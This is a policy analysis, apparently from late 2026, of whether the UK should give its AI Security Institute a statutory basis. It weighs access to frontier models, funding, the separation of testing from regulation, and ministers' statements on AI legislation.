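The simplest law would bar companies from offering a frontier model to British customers until the institute had tested it. That would have applied to GPT-6 Astra if OpenAI wanted to sell it in Britain, but the institute had already tested Astra. The institute did not have Mythos 5.1, and the law would not have applied to that model because Anthropic was offering it only to American organisations.

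Parliament could go further and require any company that sells AI in Britain to submit all its most capable models, including those it sells only abroad. Anthropic does business in Britain, including with the government, so this rule could have covered Mythos 5.1. The company would have had to choose between breaking British law and defying the White House. A legal duty might have helped it resist, since the American government had reportedly made a request rather than issued an order. But the American government could have responded with an order, as it had already blocked foreign access to Anthropic's models earlier that year. A British fine is unlikely to make an American company break American law, and the company might instead withdraw some products from Britain.

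The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that firms in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Partly for that reason, it wants international agreement as well as a domestic law. It asked ministers to publish their aims for the 2027 G20 presidency within three months, including cooperation on access to models.

A law could more easily have controlled what happened inside Britain. It could have required companies operating there to tell the institute when they were withholding a model and whether a government had asked them to. It could also have required ministers to tell Parliament about any loss of access. Neither duty would have given the institute access to Mythos 5.1, but MPs would not have had to work out what had happened from a letter, a leak and a minister's careful wording.

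### The arguments for a statute

Supporters of legislation want Parliament to write the institute's existence and main subjects into an Act. Their first aim is to protect it from abolition or redirection. Ministers redirected it in February 2025 and moved it to another department in July 2026 without needing Parliament's approval. Some of its research, such as the work on alignment, needs years of steady support.

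These premises are sound, but an Act would protect the institute less than the conclusion suggests, because a minister who could not close it could still underfund it. The Equality and Human Rights Commission already has the kind of legal basis that campaigners want for the institute. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told MPs and peers in February 2026 that its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed to perform its legal duties. The freeze amounted to a 35% cut, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026).

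Americans have had a similar debate. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* describes the funding of the institute's American counterpart as precarious and reports that members of both parties have introduced bills in Congress to give it a legal basis. A legal basis would make the American body harder to abolish, but Congress would still have to approve its funding.

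A duty to publish, with an exemption for dangerous details, would force someone to justify withholding each finding that the institute held back. This seems the most useful of the three protections, because Parliament could impose it on a British body without compelling an American company. Oddly, it is not prominent in any of the main proposals.

A right to information would address the weakness exposed in September. Byrne's committee warns that voluntary cooperation also does not guarantee that companies will report incidents or act when the government's assessment of a model is worse than their own. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but they use different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether they have met them.

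Companies' incentives to cooperate could also weaken. Oliritchie points out that the institute currently gives them a useful free service. But as models become more dangerous, a company that released a model despite a warning from the institute's staff could face a negligence claim, so it might prefer not to be warned. This is a prediction, and developers have mostly kept cooperating so far. If the prediction is right, a voluntary system would fail when the country most needed it.

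### The arguments against

Legislation moves more slowly than AI. The institute has changed its priorities several times since 2023, and if an Act had listed its subjects, it might have had to wait for Parliament each time. Legal definitions are also hard to write. There is no agreed definition of superintelligence, so Sobel's bill defines it by its ability to overcome the authorities and seriously damage national security. That ability may be difficult to establish before a system has used it.

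A well-drafted Act could avoid much of this by giving the institute a broad purpose and leaving the research agenda to its staff. Some loss of flexibility is intended, because ministers can currently remove subjects as quickly as they can add them, and they have already removed bias.

The objection about strained cooperation is more serious:

1. Companies show the institute more than they have to because it cannot punish them.
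2. If a regulator could act on what the institute learns, openness would become risky for them.
3. They would then share only what the law required, and the institute would understand their models less well.

Oliritchie argues that the institute and the regulator should be separate, with strict limits on what the institute may pass on. Companies already trust the institute not to share confidential information with the competition and communications regulators. Byrne's committee also wants separate bodies, but expects the institute's evidence to inform the limits that the regulator enforces. Some information would therefore have to pass between them, which could make companies more cautious about what they share with the institute.

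The companies' statements weaken the objection. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reports that OpenAI has called for mandatory national rules, including independent assessments and conditions for slowing or stopping development. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for legislation in November 2026 that included testing and independent evaluators. TechRadar sees some self-interest here, since rich companies can afford expensive compliance more easily than their rivals. Supporting regulation in an essay is also easier than handing over an unreleased model. But either company would find it awkward to stop cooperating because a government had done roughly what it asked.

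British policy is also to create new public bodies only as a last resort. At least 13 regulators already have some responsibility for AI. Witnesses from the equality, data protection and communications regulators told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that they preferred better coordination and funding to a single new regulator. They had an obvious interest in that answer, though they may be right about biased hiring software, which existing equality law covers. They also said that none of them could approve or refuse a new AI product in advance, which is the power the committees consider missing.

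Giving the institute a legal basis would not add to the number of public organisations, because the institute already exists. It would also be unlikely to strain cooperation with companies, which is mainly a problem for a body that can punish them. Ministers' original promise involved no new regulator and no power to compel, so they could have kept it without either difficulty.

### The government's position in late 2026

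Narayan has neither ruled out legislation nor committed to it. In August 2026 he told Reuters that the government would consider regulation if it became the right way to keep the public safe, but that he did not want to end up "obsessing only with the mechanism", according to ITPro's *Reports*.

Narayan (2026) gave a fuller account in a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. "We will legislate wherever necessary. And we won't look to law alone," he said. He compared the present with 1833, when Parliament created the first four factory inspectors because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. He concluded that governments need expert institutions as well as laws, and he praised the AI Security Institute as one. The comparison also weakens his case, because the factory inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's permission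 and the institute has no such right.

According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government announced that day that it would consider how companies and public services might identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, and would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The institute would help to plan for incidents involving AI agents. None of these measures would change the institute's legal form or give it a right to see a model. Narayan simply asked developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control.

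In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said that ministers had promised to consider, explore and look at things, but that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that even incident reporting might apply only to the operators of essential services, who would be the victims, and not to the AI companies. Her description of the announcement is accurate. The government did promise to work out the details with Parliament and technical experts, but it had first promised to consult on a law 21 months earlier.

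Byrne's committee called for a bill in a report published on 18 November, and ministers normally have two months to respond. The safeguards Burnham proposed to the Liaison Committee on 30 November depend on agreement at the G20 a year later, and he did not announce a British bill to impose them sooner. He offered the institute's expertise to help evaluate companies' models, but the companies could still decline it.
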